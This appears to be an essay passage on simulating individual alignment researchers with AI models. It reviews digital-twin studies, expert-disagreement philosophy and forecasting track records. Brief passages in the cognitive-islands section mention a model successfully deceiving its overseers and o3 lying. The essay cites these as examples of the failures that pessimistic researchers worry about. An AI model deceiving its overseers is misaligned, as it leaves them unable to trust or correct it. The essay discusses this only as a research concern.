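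Even when a new name changes the answers, the reason may be unrelated to the person. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine models personas with irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, and tested them on factual questions, reasoning and mathematics. In the worst cases, performance fell by almost 30 percentage points. The study used generic personas and open-weight models that are now fairly old. Still, an operator who replaces "Leike" with "Soares" in a prompt and gets a different answer can't conclude that the model has reasoned from Soares's views.

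### Copies of real people

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then asked the model the same questions and collected four answers to each without cherry-picking. Experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer out of the five and succeeded 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%.

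So even an early model could often fool people who knew Dennett's work well. But the experts only had to pick out his answer, and may have relied partly on style. An answer can sound like Dennett and still defend a position he would have rejected. For an operator who wants alignment research, that would be worse than a clumsy paragraph with the right argument, which is still useful.

More recent studies test opinions directly. They use digital twins, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines as models that use one person's real responses to answer new questions as that person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave them several surveys. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate them. With both the interview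 and the survey answers in its prompt, the model matched 72.8% of people's answers to held-out questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American attitudes.

Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, and when the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time. The twins' accuracy was about two-thirds of the way from the first figure to the second. Twins given only a person's demographics scored 60.4%, barely better than guessing the most common answer. The interviews and surveys didn't help the model predict what people would do in economic games with real money. If the same is true of researchers, a simulation could reproduce a researcher's stated opinions about alignment but choose different experiments than the researcher would.

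Peng and colleagues report less encouraging results in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They built twins from more than 500 survey answers per person and compared them with the real people on 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only 0.20, and the twins weren't significantly more accurate than personas based on demographics alone. The two studies used different models and asked different questions, which may explain part of the contrast. Both show that a model can be given a lot of information about someone and still answer as similar people would.

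A test can easily miss this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models predicting personality scores often stayed close to the population average, and warns that a low average error isn't evidence that a model is imitating the individual. Most people are near the average, so a model that guesses the average for everyone will usually be close. Similarly, a simulated Soares who gave a typical AI safety researcher's answers could match the real one on most questions but miss those where Soares is unusual, which are the questions for which someone would choose him over another researcher.

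How an operator builds the copy could matter too. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with one volunteer's private messages, in which fine-tuning better captured the volunteer's everyday chat style, while methods that looked up relevant messages did better on opinions and preferences. If this holds for researchers, a model fine-tuned on someone's collected works may sound convincingly like them without reliably representing their views.

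*MirrorMind* (2025) applies the lookup method to scientists. Its software finds relevant passages in an author's papers and adds them to the prompt, along with a map of the concepts the author often uses and summaries of how the author's thinking has changed. The summaries help because researchers change their minds, and a model that blends 20 years of writing might defend a position that its author has abandoned. Someone therefore also has to decide which year's version of a researcher to simulate, a choice that an operator could easily overlook.

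### Prolific writers are the easiest to simulate

All of these methods need text, and a model can learn far more from someone who has published thousands of pages than from someone who has published a few papers. Prolific writers therefore have an advantage before anyone compares the researchers' judgement.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models know individual writers. Models had to name the writer of a single text, with no web access or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for ICML, a major machine learning conference, even though the reviews had never been public. But accuracy depended heavily on how familiar the writer was. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of short stories by people it rated as well known to it, 20% of those by people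 it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by unknown writers.

Recognising a writer is easier than imitating one, so these percentages don't measure how good a simulation would be. But a model that can't recognise someone's writing probably hasn't learned much that would help it imitate them. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) notes that models imitate some authors more readily than others, and that simple prompts that include little of an author's text tend not to reproduce that author's style. It leaves the reasons open, so the amount of writing may not be the only factor.

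Relying on public writing favours alignment researchers who blog over those who mainly write joint papers, advise students or work on confidential company projects. A joint paper may not reveal which author held which opinion. An internal memo might show a researcher's judgement better than anything they have published, but the model won't have seen it. If the operator asks for such a researcher by name, the model will probably fill the gaps with what a typical researcher would say. The operator might then find the simulation bland and conclude that the real person has little to offer.

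The operator can partly correct for this. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations based on one two-hour interview, about 6,500 words on average, were 69.4% accurate, compared with 60.4% for those based on demographics. An interview about alignment could similarly help a model simulate a researcher who rarely publishes, if the researcher agreed to it. To find out who needs an interview, the operator could ask the model how well it knows each candidate. Desai and colleagues found that a model's answer predicts whether it can identify the person's writing.

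### A fidelity test with 30 questions

An operator can test whether a model distinguishes two researchers by finding 30 questions with two possible answers on which they disagree, such as whether a particular safety method will still work on the next generation of models. Both researchers write down their answers privately before anyone runs the simulations. Those answers must not be in the model's training data or prompt, or it could pass by recalling them. The model answers all 30 questions as the first researcher and, separately, as the second.

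A simulation that chose at random would match its target on 15 questions on average. It would sometimes do better by luck, and the chance of at least 20 matches is the sum of the chances of exactly 20, exactly 21 and so on up to 30:

P(20 or more) = [C(30,20) + C(30,21) + … + C(30,30)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.049

C(30,20) is the number of ways to pick which 20 of the 30 questions the simulation matches, and 2³⁰ is the number of possible patterns of matches and misses. A simulation that guesses at random matches 20 or more about 5% of the time. That makes 20 a reasonable pass mark, though a simulation that scores exactly 20 still gets a third of the questions wrong.

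A similar success rate is much weaker evidence when there are fewer questions. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to impersonate one member of their team, using ten years of personal messages, and had the author's friends and colleagues chat with both the system and the author. They picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds (65%), almost the same proportion as 20 out of 30, but random guessing would produce 13 or more about 13% of the time. In other rounds, the system competed against the author's friends, who were also pretending to be the author, and won 7 of 10. Random guessing would produce 7 or more wins about 17% of the time. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore treat both results as only suggestive.

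A fairly good simulation can also fail the 30-question test, where passing means scoring 20 or more. A simulation that matches its target 80% of the time in the long run will pass about 97% of tests, one that matches 70% of the time will pass about 73%, and one that matches 60% of the time will pass 29%. An operator who wants to tell a mediocre simulation from a random one needs more than 30 questions.

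Both simulated researchers have to take the test, because the model could pass as one of them without imitating anyone. Suppose it ignores the names and always gives its own default opinions, which happen to agree with the first researcher on 24 of the 30 questions. The first simulation will pass easily. But the two researchers disagree on every question, so the same answers will match the second researcher on only six. If the model gives identical answers under both names, the two scores add up to 30, so they can't both reach the pass mark of 20. Two simulations that each answered at random would both pass only about once in 400 tests.

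Some further checks would make the result easier to interpret. The operator could run the questions with an invented name, to see how much the answers change when the name carries no information. The researchers could answer the questions again two weeks later, as Park and colleagues' participants did. If one of them repeats only 25 of their 30 answers, the operator shouldn't expect the simulation to do much better. The operator should also settle on a prompt before the test, or save new questions for testing the final prompt. Someone who tries ten prompts and keeps the best score has about a 40% chance of passing even if every simulation answers at random.

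Two-way questions are easy to score, but answering them is very different from carrying out a research project. A simulated Soares might match the real one on 28 of 30 questions and then, three months into a project, pursue an idea that Soares would have dropped. A harder test would give the simulation and the real researcher the same unpublished paper, ask each for the most serious problem with it, and compare their answers. No version of the test can show that the researcher is right, because a perfect simulation would reproduce the researcher's mistakes.

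## Can a selector tell which expert is right without already taking a side?

A selector who has tested fidelity still has to judge whose views on alignment are more likely to be true. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the general problem to Plato, who had Socrates ask whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosophers in this section write about doctors, climate scientists and moral advisers, so applying their arguments to alignment researchers is an inference.

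### A novice facing two experts

In the novice/two-expert problem, two people who claim expertise give conflicting answers, and a novice must decide which to believe. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or none trusted enough to test the experts against, and can't become an expert in time. A government official choosing between a simulated Leike and a simulated Soares could easily be in this position.

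Goldman lists five sources of evidence that might help. The novice can listen to the arguments the experts make for their own views and against each other's. They can ask how many other experts agree with each side, though agreement adds nothing if those experts only repeat what someone else thinks. They can consult people with meta-expertise (the ability to recognise who is an expert) or look at credentials such as degrees, which are a formal version of this. They can look for interests and biases that might distort an expert's answer. They can also check the experts' track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best source. A novice can do this when a claim that only experts could assess at first becomes one that anybody can check. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day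 will know.

A novice who can't judge what experts say can sometimes still learn from how they argue. Suppose one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence from the other, who never answers back. The novice can't tell whether any of the rebuttals are sound, but a plausible explanation for the pattern is that the first expert knows more about the question. If so, the first expert's conclusion is also more likely to be true. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice is drawing a conclusion about the experts and not directly about the subject.

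He considers it a fallible sign, and puts even less weight on how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also do this. Grundmann, in *Experts*, a later chapter with the same short title, doubts that debating performance carries much weight. A quack may perform as well as a real expert, and a novice would already need to be an expert to tell good objections from bad ones. In Soares and Karnofsky's exchange, each had replies to the other's main arguments, so a novice couldn't have used this sign to choose between them.

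### A selector who is an alignment researcher

An AI company would probably ask one of its own researchers to choose whom to simulate. That researcher wouldn't be a novice, and Goldman treats how experts judge one another as a separate problem, using an account from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In direct calibration, a scientist uses their own opinions about the subject to judge how reliable a colleague is. In indirect calibration, the scientist relies on the opinions of other colleagues whom they have already judged directly, so both methods start from the scientist's own opinions.

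This can work well if those opinions are good. Suppose a selector compares candidates' answers with their own on questions that have two possible answers. The selector is right with probability s, a candidate is right with probability c, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = sc + (1 − s)(1 − c)

A selector who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate candidate on 74% of questions and with a 60% accurate candidate on 56%, and so will correctly prefer the first. A selector who is right half the time will agree with every candidate on half the questions and learn nothing. A selector who is right only 30% of the time will agree with the better candidate on 34% of questions and with the worse one on 46%, and so will choose the worse one.

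Even a good selector can choose badly if a candidate shares their errors. Suppose a selector who is right 80% of the time must choose between a former student who always gives the same answers as the selector and another candidate who is right 90% of the time. The student is right only 80% of the time, but looks better to the selector because they agree on every question.

Suppose the selector shares Leike's view that evaluating research is easier than generating it. She reviews the candidates' past claims and concludes that Leike has mostly been right and Soares mostly wrong. To check her conclusion, she asks three colleagues, whom she trusts because they seem to her to have usually been right about alignment. Unsurprisingly, they prefer Leike too. She then simulates Leike and finds the results convincing by the same standards that led her to choose him. A selector who shared Soares's views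 could follow the same steps just as carefully and end up simulating Soares.

Experts in every field judge one another by their own opinions, but they can often correct those opinions. If two chemists disagree about a melting point, they can measure it. The one who was wrong can then reconsider her answer and her ratings of any colleagues she had marked down for giving the right one. When a disagreement is deep, the selector also uses her own standards to decide whether a result counts as a correction. For example, she might test her accuracy by judging an AI's alignment papers, which Soares and Karnofsky expected to judge differently from each other. She would then be relying on the same judgment she was trying to test, and might never learn whether she is right 80% of the time or 30%.

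### Setting the disputed question aside

A fair-minded selector might try to ignore her opinion on the disputed question and rank the researchers on everything else. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, explains when this is possible. He argues that people who discover a disagreement should ask how likely they would have thought each side to be right before they worked through the question. Two friends who get different answers to 5,243,324 × 922 can do this easily, because what each knows about the other's training and record in arithmetic doesn't depend on the answer. If they considered each other equally good beforehand, each should now think the other just as likely to be right.

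Elga supports this view by considering someone who favours their own side. Suppose you are 70% confident of being right whenever you disagree with a friend, although you started with no reason to think you were the better judge. After 100 independent disagreements, you should be more than 99.9% confident that you were right more often than your friend. You would have become almost certain that you are the better judge just by noticing that you disagree. A selector who marks Soares down every time he disagrees with her does much the same thing, unless she has a separate reason to think she is the better judge.

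Separate reasons are hard to find when many disputed questions are connected. Elga's example is Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. According to Elga, Ann doesn't have to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own, because she never considered Beth an equally good judge of this question. He adds that on controversial issues, the people we consider equally good judges tend to share our views already.

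Alignment researchers' disagreements are connected in a similar way. Whether training an AI to do alignment research makes it dangerous depends partly on how much good research relies on pursuing subgoals, and researchers' views on that depend partly on how much they trust thought experiments. A selector who sets aside only the question of danger will still rank Soares and Karnofsky by their answers to the other two. If she sets aside all three, she can still compare the two men's intelligence, honesty and knowledge of the arguments, but both would probably do well. She could also count the hours each has spent on the question of danger, but that didn't persuade Karnofsky to defer to Soares.

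Elga wanted to show that people can take disagreement seriously without abandoning all their controversial beliefs. His argument may reassure Ann and Beth, who can both reasonably keep trusting their own side. It is less helpful to a selector, who may have to justify her choice to both sides.

### Is alignment research a cognitive island?

In some fields, outsiders may have no way to tell who is an expert. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), calls a field a cognitive island if only experts in it can recognise other experts. To be an island, a field must have no test of expertise whose results non-experts can understand, and no link to another field that has one. Axe-throwing fails the first condition, because anyone can hand a supposed expert an axe and point to a target. Particle physics probably meets the first but fails the second, because nuclear engineers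 rely on it and anyone can see whether their reactors work. Nguyen suspects that morality and aesthetics are islands. He also describes "cognitive swamps", where tests exist but are so obscure that outsiders are nearly helpless for a while, and suggests that high-end finance before the mortgage crash may have been one.

The empirical part of alignment research doesn't look like an island. Someone who understood none of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents tried could still have seen which scored best on the benchmarks. Choosing good benchmarks takes expertise, but outsiders can judge some results, such as whether a model helped a user build a bomb. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that people who don't know how ChatGPT works can easily tell when it breaks down, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing.

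But some alignment failures are less obvious. A model that successfully deceived its overseers would seem to work, and the more pessimistic researchers worry about failures like this, among others. Outsiders can't test these researchers' speculative claims about much more capable systems today. Some of the claims will eventually become easy to check, like a prediction of the eclipse in 2130, but too late to help the selector.

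Speculative alignment research draws on machine learning, economics and philosophy, but drawing on a successful field doesn't show that someone has used its ideas correctly. Particle physics is supported by the technology that depends on it, since reactors would fail if engineers were relying on bad physics. No working technology obviously depends on Soares's argument in the same way. Its best support may be the early warnings about reinforcement learning and deception, which a selector could consider confirmed by o3's lying. But Leike also knows about o3 and is still optimistic, so that evidence is harder to interpret than a working reactor.

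The speculative part of alignment research therefore seems to be at least a swamp, and perhaps an island for now. A selector could easily mistake success in the empirical part for good judgement in the speculative part. Someone whose training methods do well on benchmarks probably knows a lot about current models, but may be no better than a rival at predicting how a superintelligence would behave.

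Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful on an island, contrary to philosophers who think it's useless there because the novices who need it can't find it. Experts need advice too, and someone with fairly good judgement can choose good advisers. But seeking advice won't help someone whose judgement is bad to begin with. His example is a member of the Ku Klux Klan, who will probably choose a moral adviser who makes him worse. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber, and argues that people can end up in one without being lazy or dishonest. The selector who is right 30% of the time is at risk of this, because she will choose a researcher who shares her mistakes, become more confident in them, and then use them to choose the next researcher. With fast simulations, she could repeat this cycle several times in a week.

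### Advisers and authorities

Perhaps the selector doesn't have to find out who is right. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey distinguishes treating an expert as an authority, whose word replaces your own reasons, from treating an expert as an adviser, whose word and reasons you weigh along with all your other evidence. Jurors do the second when experts testify for both sides. Lackey thinks we should always treat experts as advisers.

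The main argument for treating experts as authorities is that people who override a better judge will make more mistakes. In one kind of experiment, a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light 25%, and subjects have to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green only 75% of the time, so they are right on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of the flashes. Lackey replies that people could do even better than the rats by following the expert except when they know the expert is wrong, which requires them to keep weighing their own reasons. This matters more for an operator, because a simulated researcher can make mistakes that the real one wouldn't.

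On this view, a selector could read what both a simulated Leike and a simulated Soares say, and treat their disagreement as additional evidence. Lackey says that even when she can't tell which expert is more reliable, she can tell which one explains the issues clearly, listens well and is open-minded. Hospital ethics consultants are useful in this way, helping doctors and patients think through decisions even though people disagree widely about ethics.

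Qualities such as patience and clarity are a poor guide to which simulated researcher is right, because they may come from the assistant's training and not from the person being imitated. The selector also has to be able to weigh the researchers' reasons. Lackey considers the objection that a complete novice can't do this, using the example of someone listening to a forensic scientist talk about gunshot residue. She replies that the listener may know nothing about gunshot residue but still have plenty of evidence that the scientist is reliable, and so can give the scientist's word a lot of weight. This is a good answer for an established field like forensic science. In speculative alignment research, people also disagree about who is reliable, so the selector still has to decide whom to trust.

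The adviser model also assumes that somebody weighs the advice before acting on it. If an operator runs thousands of copies of a researcher, the copies will make many decisions a day about which experiments to run and which ideas to drop. Nobody will weigh the reasons for most of these decisions, so the simulated researcher will effectively be an authority.

### Levy's case for abandoning the problem

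Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/expert problem. He argues that using any of Goldman's five sources of evidence requires expertise that novices don't have. For example, agreement among experts counts for more if they reached their views independently. But scientists legitimately rely on one another all the time, and only someone who knows the field well can tell when they do so too much. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts try to settle questions outside their own field, and they already consider experts unreliable when they do this. Levy argues that a novice who tries to settle a dispute between experts is at least as unreliable.

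Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria, but thinks they mostly use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust a professor from one of them. Climate sceptics can check credentials just as carefully, but with institutions that other people distrust. If he is right, applying the criteria more carefully wouldn't help someone who trusts the wrong institutions.

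Grundmann is more optimistic. He suggests that novices should first trust science as an institution, unless they see signs that it is working badly, and then follow whatever most scientists in the field agree on. That is reasonable advice about climate change, but it doesn't help much when qualified alignment researchers are split.

A selector who simulates researchers has to choose among them, but she could follow Levy's advice and stop claiming that her choice rests on neutral criteria. She could say openly whom she trusted to begin with and how that led to her choice, so that people who don't share her starting point can object. Levy recommends changing the environment so that signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability more closely. He compares this with the trade associations and stock exchanges that helped buyers once they could no longer rely on knowing a seller personally. Developing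 more tests whose results an outsider can understand might do something similar for alignment research, and would also shrink the swamp.

### When the selector can't follow the reasons

A selector can learn from the researchers' reasons without being as good as they are. Levy acknowledges that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, because the judge can build on whatever the experts agree about. Leike's view of evaluation is similar. A selector who couldn't have thought of an argument may still be able to follow it, find the step where a simulated Leike and a simulated Soares disagree, and concentrate on that step.

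If the work is too difficult even for that, the selector has to rely on indirect signs, which are weaker evidence for simulations than for people. Speed and fluency show very little when the same model writes both sides of the debate. If one side has no rebuttal, the model may know less about that researcher. The debates about tutoring in He and colleagues' study reached the real experts' decision only about half the time. That is some reason not to expect a debate between simulated experts to reveal who is right, although the task was very different.

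Some experts can't fully explain their reasons. Grundmann mentions the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many difficult problems without proofs. A simulated researcher with that kind of talent would give the selector conclusions but few reasons to weigh. A simulated Soares might find it easier to say who won his imaginary game than to explain why one move was more far-fetched than another.

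The selector could also try to become more competent. Goldman assumes that limits such as time, cost and ability prevent novices from becoming experts before they have to decide, but a simulated researcher could answer questions for weeks at little cost. Lackey thinks that a good adviser increases people's understanding, and Karnofsky did learn something from Soares. But Grundmann points out that people have successfully taught astrology, phrenology and alchemy to students who went on to apply and teach them. After a month with a simulated Soares, the selector might be a better judge of alignment research or might just have adopted his standards. She could reduce this risk by also studying with a simulated Leike and asking each to criticise the other's lessons, though she would still have to decide which criticisms were right.

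## What does a track record show?

Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence about an expert. For an alignment researcher, though, "track record" could mean a forecasting record or a research record. A forecasting record compares someone's predictions with what happened. A research record covers their ideas, experiments and arguments, and whether these held up when other people tested or built on them.

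Someone can have a good record in forecasting and a poor one in research, or the reverse. Forecasters usually answer questions that other people have written, and every confident mistake lowers their score. Researchers choose their own questions, and one method that works can make up for nine that fail, as long as somebody can tell which one works. A person who starts a new field may make bad predictions about it for years. A forecaster can do well by assuming that current trends will continue, but that doesn't help anyone invent a safety method.

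An operator who simulates a researcher mostly wants research, so the research record is the more relevant one. But when no benchmark can settle a question, the operator relies on the researcher's judgement, for example about whether a method will still work on a more capable model, and that judgement is a forecast. The most useful record would therefore consist of forecasts about research, such as which methods will still work on the next generation of models and which results other teams will reproduce.

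Research records are hard for outsiders to judge. Citations show how many people relied on a piece of work, not whether it is right. Huang's *Track Records* gives the example of priming, the idea that a passing exposure to a word or image can influence what people do next. Priming quickly became common in psychological research, but a series of the published results later failed to replicate. In alignment, researchers may not even agree on whether a piece of work has held up. Soares and Karnofsky expected this kind of disagreement over an AI's papers. Forecasts are easier to score, so the best-documented records are forecasting records, and most of the scored questions are about how fast AI improves.

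### Three years after the tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and its four months of discussion moved neither side much. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how well the participants predicted them.

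Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Participants did have forecasting skill, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

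The two groups had similar overall scores but made different mistakes. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, while the experts overestimated progress in climate technology more than the superforecasters did. For example, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Which group a selector preferred would therefore depend on whether they scored only the AI questions or only the hydrogen question.

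None of this helps much in deciding who is right about catastrophic risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Good forecasters could still be better than others at judging those risks, since nobody knows yet what will happen by 2100. But the accurate forecasters were divided about the risks, so a selector who follows them still has to choose between the worried and the unworried. With only 38 questions, luck also makes differences in accuracy harder to measure and could hide a modest correlation.

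A later survey reached a similar result with a very different group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Their forecasts for some benchmarks were almost exact. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the true figure of $30.4 billion. People who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as people who expected this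 later (p = 0.39).

Short-run questions may be bad at separating the two sides. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the tournament's participants agreed much more about what AI would do in the near future than about its risks. If two people make nearly the same forecast, the outcome can't favour either by much.

### How much one surprising result is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecaster over another. It is the probability that one of them gave to the outcome, divided by the probability that the other gave. Multiplying the odds from before the outcome by this ratio gives the odds after it:

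odds after = odds before × (probability A gave to the outcome / probability B gave to the outcome)

In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. Domain experts in the tournament had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%, a likelihood ratio of 8.6 / 2.3, or about 3.7. A selector who began with even odds on which group had the better picture of AI progress should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, a probability of about 79%. Both groups thought the result unlikely, and the experts are favoured only because they gave it a higher probability.

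Participants in the tournament also forecast results on three AI benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The experts gave the actual outcomes a higher probability on all three.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
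| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four outcomes in the table provide more evidence for the experts than one outcome would, but far less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four ratios together. Multiplying them would be correct only if the outcomes were independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, and a superforecaster who had known the MATH result in advance would presumably have raised the other three forecasts.

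Even if the 79% were reliable, it would apply only to forecasts of AI progress. The olympiad result would be direct evidence about whether alignment is hard only if a gold medal were more likely, or less likely, when alignment is hard than when it is easy. It's difficult to see why it would be, since a model that writes excellent proofs could be honest with its overseers or could deceive them. If a gold medal is equally likely whether alignment is hard or easy, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

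The result might still matter indirectly, because whoever understands AI progress better may also understand alignment better. Suppose the selector thinks there is a probability q that the group with the better picture of progress is also the better judge of alignment. The probability that the experts are the better judges of alignment is then:

0.79q + 0.21(1 − q)

If the two abilities are unrelated, q is 0.5 and the answer is 50%, the same as before the olympiad. If q is 0.6, the answer is about 56%. The selector would need a q of 0.9 to reach 73%. Careful thinking presumably helps with both subjects, so q is probably above 0.5, but nobody can measure it without first knowing who is right about alignment.

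### Christiano and Yudkowsky's olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, publicly disagreed about how AI would do at the same contest. They had debated AI progress in November 2021, and Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set out their predictions. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the same time limits as the human contestants. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano treated this as exactly 16% after giving him a chance to revise it. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests.

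Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold. Yudkowsky had given this a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so the likelihood ratio for a gold medal was 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one bit. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 92 / 84 in Christiano's favour, or about 1.1, which is about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky had more to gain because he had given the higher probability to something both men thought unlikely.

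OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison) quotes one of the company's researchers as saying that the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Christiano accepted that the prediction had come true. A selector who started with even odds should move to 2 to 1, or about 67%, in favour of Yudkowsky's picture of AI progress. If she also thinks there is a 60% chance that the better judge of progress is the better judge of alignment, she should be only about 53% confident that Yudkowsky is the better judge of alignment.

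Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem doesn't show that he predicted better than Yudkowsky. According to Planned Obsolescence, the blog of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, every model in 2025 failed problem 6, which is typically the hardest. But Yudkowsky hadn't given a probability for that event, so we can't calculate a ratio between their probabilities.

The ratio also depends on which forecasters are compared. One commenter on Christiano's post gave an AI a 30% chance of winning gold and, when asked why, said it was just an intuition. The olympiad result favours that commenter over Yudkowsky by 30 / 16, or about 1.9, nearly as strongly as it favours Yudkowsky over Christiano. It also favours Christiano over the tournament's superforecasters by about 3.5, although the superforecasters were answering a slightly different question at a later date. Nobody would choose to simulate the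 commenter on this evidence, and the evidence for simulating Yudkowsky is hardly better.

Christiano was cautious about what the bet could show. He expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI abilities rise very suddenly, from 30% to 50%. Both bear on alignment, because a sudden rise would leave less time to correct mistakes. But he called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said it had little to do with deep facts about intelligence. He had originally added that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, but withdrew this after a commenter objected that neither man had put much effort into the question. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people wanted to know whose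 model of AI was right.

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for other bets but couldn't find another clean disagreement that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky suggested that the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky would win if the end of the world seemed too close for four more years of growth, though Christiano admitted that a bet paying out right before the end is "kind of unsatisfying". This question was much closer to their real disagreement than the olympiad was, and for that reason it might take decades to settle.

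### When everyone follows the best record

Huang's paper raises a different problem. A community that relies on track records may end up with worse beliefs and a worse idea of who its experts are, even if everyone can see perfectly accurate records. Her evidence is a computer simulation, which shows how this can happen but not whether it has happened in any real group of scientists.

The simulated scientists, or agents, are trying to find out how often a biased coin lands heads. There are six possibilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. In every round, each agent tosses the coin once and updates its beliefs, some agents more accurately than others. An agent can also consult the agents with the best track records. A selective agent consults only the top 5%, while the most open-minded one consults the top half. It averages their beliefs and mixes the result with its own:

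new belief = c × belief from its own evidence + (1 − c) × average belief of the agents it consults

Each agent has a fixed number c between 0 and 1. An agent with c = 1 ignores everyone else, and one with c = 0 relies on others entirely. The agents share only their conclusions, not their tosses.

Each agent builds a track record by predicting the next toss. If an agent thinks the coin is equally likely to land heads 20% or 40% of the time, it predicts a 30% chance of heads. Its score for the round is 1 minus the squared error, a version of the Brier score. The agent scores 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if it lands tails. Its track record is the average of these scores, and every agent can see everyone's average.

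Huang compared this community with one in which agents rank each other the same way but never adopt each other's beliefs. Over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, the agents that listened to the best performers had, on average, less accurate beliefs about the coin than those that worked alone. The agents consulted most were also much less likely to be the accurate ones.

Early luck is part of the explanation. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and one agent believes this while another believes 80%. If both predict the same tosses, the mistaken agent will have the better record after five tosses if at least four are heads, which happens about 34% of the time. After 50 tosses it would need at least 36 heads, which happens only about 5% of the time. In Huang's model, the other agents start copying whoever is ahead well before then, so a lucky agent's mistake spreads.

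More tosses don't easily solve this problem, because the agents' beliefs have become so similar that their records barely differ. Huang's example is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and two agents who believe 70% and 72%. The less accurate agent loses an average of only 0.0004 points more per toss. Even if both predict the same tosses, they need about 8,400 before the expected gap is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

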